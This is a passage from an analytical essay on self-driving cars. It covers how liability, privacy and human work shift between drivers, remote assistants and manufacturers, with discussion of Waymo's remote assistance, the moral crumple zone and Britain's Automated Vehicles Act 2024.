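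Suppose an owner blocks her car from sending data to its maker and refuses software updates. The maker can't find out that the car misjudges cyclists, and couldn't fix the fault even if it knew. It could then plausibly argue that it isn't responsible for the next accident. An owner who accepts constant monitoring and automatic updates has a better claim against the maker, but she also lets it track where she goes.

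Boeglin proposes that regulators allow a self-driving car to reduce its users' freedom and privacy only on two conditions. Users' liability must fall by an equivalent amount, and the benefits, such as cheaper insurance administration, must outweigh the harm to society from the lost freedom and privacy.

Driver-assistance cars do badly on the first condition. The driver accepts a camera pointed at her face but remains liable for crashes, and the recording may help prove that she was looking away. The camera may well save lives, but that counts toward the second condition, and Boeglin requires both. A driverless taxi does better because its passenger gives up control and a good deal of privacy but has almost no liability. For connected cars, the result depends on whether liability is actually removed from the user or just becomes harder to trace.

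Boeglin, like Goldenfein and his co-authors, thinks that a change in who controls the car affects more than safety. But Boeglin's bargain is between a user and a company, and it leaves out the woman at the crossing. The driverless car films her, but she was never liable for its driving, so a reduction in liability gives her nothing in return. There is also no obvious way to measure whether a reduction in liability is "equivalent" to a record of someone's visits to a clinic. Goldenfein and his co-authors avoid this problem by not proposing how much privacy to trade for how much liability, but that leaves regulators without a test to apply.

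### Guidance for law and design

Goldenfein, Mulligan, Nissenbaum and Ju offer their model as a guide to the technical, legal and social arrangements that each of the three cars would need, without telling governments which to prefer. The practical advice is therefore to choose a kind of transport system before writing rules for it, and to design the vehicle and the rules together.

A proposal by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin shows why the order matters. *Commuting to Mars* reports their view that once cars that can drive without human intervention make up perhaps a quarter of registered vehicles, national legislation should replace state law on injuries from their crashes. Manufacturers alone would be liable, through a compulsory fund. This suits the fully driverless archetype well, because the manufacturer controls most of what could go wrong and an injured person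 would not have to prove fault.

The scheme would suit connected cars less well. If a city's junction computer caused a crash, the manufacturers' fund would pay, and the city would have little financial reason to fix the computer. Driver-assistance cars would fall outside the scheme, however common they became, and their drivers would still be liable for crashes under the old rules. A legislature that recognized the differences between the three kinds of car could repair both gaps by making network operators contribute to the fund and by shifting some liability to carmakers whose systems encourage drivers to look away.

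## Where the human goes when the car drives

If the handoff model is right, automating a car should give people different work and responsibilities rather than simply relieve them of both. Drivers of partly automated cars now supervise the system, staff in distant offices help driverless taxis, and British law has created a role for someone who sits behind the wheel without driving.

### Supervising a car

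Google's 2013 tests showed how readily people stop supervising a car that drives well. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, which Yehuda Perry and Tawfiq Ammari of Rutgers University released in February 2026, describes more fully what supervising involves. They interviewed 16 American owners of Level 2 and Level 3 cars for 45 to 90 minutes each. All had driven their cars for at least six months, thirteen were men, and twelve drove Teslas. Perry and Ammari found them through social media and flyers at charging stations, and drew their categories from the transcripts.

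The drivers described predictable, frightening and accidental takeovers. One woman said her car gave up control only when it lacked the information it needed. One man said his car could disengage at a right-angle bend on a back road, where an inattentive driver could "theoretically drive off a cliff". He could also take over by accident, because the system switched off if he flinched and gripped the steering wheel. To avoid this, he kept his elbow on the armrest so that he pressed the wheel just hard enough for the car to detect him.

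Conventional drivers don't have to do this work. These drivers also had to learn, mostly by trial and error, where the software failed. One avoided using it near crowded boardwalks. Another grabbed the wheel at a construction site where the painted lane line ran under a concrete barrier. The man with his elbow on the armrest found it exhausting to be constantly ready, but he also said that on the highway you could "sing and dance and eat dinner" as long as you held the wheel and watched the road. So automation may make some trips easier and others harder for the same person.

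Perry and Ammari argue that takeovers blur accountability. After a crash, someone has to decide whether the driver was paying enough attention and whether the car gave her enough warning. The manufacturer holds most of the evidence. Only one driver could give the researchers her Tesla's data logs, which she could get because California lets residents request their data. Another driver regularly pressed a button that sent recordings to the company's engineers. His car eventually got better at handling the gravel road to his house, but he never found out whether his recordings were the reason.

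Interviews with sixteen people, most of them men with Teslas, can't show how common any of this is. The interviewees were also recalling past events, and later software may have changed how the cars behave. But the interviews are good evidence that the new work exists, which is enough for this part of the handoff argument.

### The moral crumple zone

Perry and Ammari conclude that these drivers occupy a "moral crumple zone", a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

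One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little experience of flying by hand at high altitude, then stalled the aircraft. Automation contributed to their error by depriving them of practice and then returning control at a difficult moment.

The idea fits when someone has a formal duty to prevent a failure, lacks the time or information to do it, and gets more of the blame than her control warrants. The interviews support the first two conditions much better than the third. Their main example of blame is second-hand, from a driver who had read that Tesla blamed a crash on the owner's choice of the shortest following distance. She objected that everyone in her area used that setting, because other drivers would cut into a larger gap.

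The backup driver in the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. She alone faced charges, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been watching a television show on her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road, so she had some control and some of the blame was hers. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its backup drivers attentive. Elish's idea is more useful for explaining why criminal responsibility stopped with her, when the company had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

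### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no driver to hold responsible, but people still help it remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, although assistants are not assigned to fixed groups of cars. They answer questions that the cars send when the software needs help deciding how to proceed. The ratio may have changed since then, because Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) estimated the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October.

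About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Senator Edward Markey had written to seven companies in February, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) summarises their replies. Waymo was the only one with assistants overseas, and it required them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one.

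Companies also differ in what they let the staff do. Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. At Waymo, only a US-based team that responds to crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

All seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in. Waymo, however, has 70 assistants on duty around the clock, which comes to 705,600 minutes of work a week, and it reported more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants were busy every minute, they would average less than two minutes of help per ride, so Waymo's cars must drive themselves for most of a typical journey.

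The handoff model's five elements help to show how the functions of the taxi driver's job have been split up. Software does the steering and braking, remote assistants help to interpret confusing scenes, and the incident team talks to the police and arranges towing. Other people clean the car, and a depot worker told Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, that this includes removing human faeces from the back seat. The new components include the staff, a data link and an office.

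The connections have changed too. A remote assistant sees only what the car transmits and moves on to another car after answering a question, whereas a taxi driver sees the whole street and stays with one passenger for the whole trip. The trigger was presumably Waymo's commercial desire to run taxis without drivers before its software could deal with every situation alone. The resulting handoff goes in the unexpected direction, from software back to people. Waymo and its critics disagree about the remaining element, mode.

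### Advice or control

Waymo says its assistants advise and do not drive. The software sends them questions and can reject their answers. The company objects to comparisons with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while its assistants do not follow a car. The other companies Markey questioned also assured him that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

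A federal investigation cited by Markey's office found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The software could have rejected the answer, but it had requested help because its confidence was low, so it may have had little basis for doing so. In that situation, advice can determine what the car does almost as much as a command would.

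Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture, but it offers no evidence of either. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 7 feet during the shorter delay and 11 feet during the longer one. In his report, the senator cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but he acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote advice. A delay in receiving advice matters less if the car is standing still while it waits.

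Koopman (2026) answers Waymo more bluntly in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that all driverless taxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together. The arithmetic above counts against the first claim, at least if "driver" means someone who steers. The second is right, and the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make a similar point in *Humans in the Loop*. They warn policymakers against adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together. An assistant who is good at recognising school buses may still give a wrong answer if the car sends a poor image or a confusing question.

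The distinction between advice and control also affects who is responsible. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish people who merely monitor a machine from people whom the machine consults partway through a task. They want the law to recognise such differences so that it does not scapegoat people who could have done little. Waymo's assistants are consulted in this way, and they have real influence over the outcome. But if Waymo is right that its software makes the final decision, then accepting a bad answer is a software failure, and the company should be held responsible.

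So far the authorities have mostly pursued companies rather than individual remote assistants. In November 2026 federal regulators were investigating whether Waymo's software fix had worked, after its cars reportedly continued to pass stopped school buses, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The moral crumple zone therefore fits remote assistants less well than supervising drivers, although an employer could still discipline an assistant for an error that the employer's own system made likely.

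### The user-in-charge

Britain has tried to settle responsibility by statute before self-driving cars become common. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or monitoring it to intervene immediately. It must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. A company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for how the vehicle behaves.

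Some authorised cars will still need someone who can take over. While the system is on, that person is the "user-in-charge". She cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives, so if it speeds or runs a red light, regulators deal with the company. She remains responsible for things like insurance and making sure children wear seat belts, and she must stay fit to drive. On journeys without a user-in-charge, such as driverless taxi rides, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle.

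The car can return control by issuing a "transition demand", which must give the user-in-charge enough time to respond. If she doesn't respond, the car must still deal with the situation safely, but her immunity ends when the time runs out. *The UnScripted Trip*, by Yu, Berrio Perez and colleagues including Ju (2026), describes a card game about such moments. Players spin one wheel for what the human is doing, such as taking a nap, and another for what the car does, such as requesting a takeover, and then discuss what design or policy would help. The paper is a workshop proposal and reports no findings, so it can't show whether the British rule would work.

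The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, the user-in-charge role still exists only in legislation in late 2026.

The Act addresses much of the concern that Goldenfein and his co-authors raise about responsibility. Under it, a change in who drives changes who is answerable, so a court doesn't have to work this out after a crash. An earlier law, from 2018, also makes the insurer pay victims of a self-driving car first and recover the money from the manufacturer afterwards, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove which component failed.

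But the Act gives a driver no immunity if the car lacks authorisation, however much of the steering and braking the software does. Most of the people Perry and Ammari interviewed would be in this position. The Act helps them indirectly, by making it an offence to market such a car in a way that could confuse people into thinking it drives itself. It does little about the more basic problem that supervising software is hard.

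### Which human, and how much work

Goldenfein has since turned his attention from the car to the person in "Lost in the Loop", a chapter published in July 2026 in *Global Governance by Data*, a collection on law and algorithms. The question in its subtitle is who the "human in the loop" is, meaning the person whom designers or lawmakers keep in an automated process. The handoff model tends to overlook that question because it treats a person as one component among others.

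In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein (2026) argues that the law creates several kinds of human oversight of automated decision-making (ADM), though lawmakers and scholars treat it as a single thing. The overseer may be a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input", and each has a different relationship with the organisation that controls the automation. He also contends that human oversight makes people responsible when they should not be, and that studies consistently find it does not improve performance. On his account, organisations use it partly to manage their own liability.

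This makes the 2020 article's analysis more precise without contradicting it. A Tesla owner and a Waymo assistant both help software to drive, but the owner bought the car, while the assistant works on the company's terms. Waymo can train its assistants, move their work to another country or replace them. Tesla can't do any of that to its customers, but it can leave them with the legal duties of a driver. An analyst who listed "human" as a component in both systems would miss these differences.

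The cases confirm that automation redistributes responsibility and creates new kinds of work. Responsibility stays with a supervising driver, moves to the company that runs a driverless taxi, and under the British Act will shift whenever a user-in-charge turns the system on or off. The model did not predict that some of the new work would go to another continent. Its definition of a fully driverless car excludes the occupants from driving but doesn't specify what anyone else does.

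The model also doesn't measure how much work remains. Driverless taxis have removed most of the driving labour, so it would be misleading to say that automation moves this work instead of removing it. Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 3,000 drivers at a time if all of them had been on the road, compared with about 70 remote assistants. Cleaners, technicians and other staff narrow the gap, but taxis with drivers need cleaning and repairs too. Outsiders cannot tell how quickly the remaining driving labour is disappearing while the companies keep their intervention rates secret.
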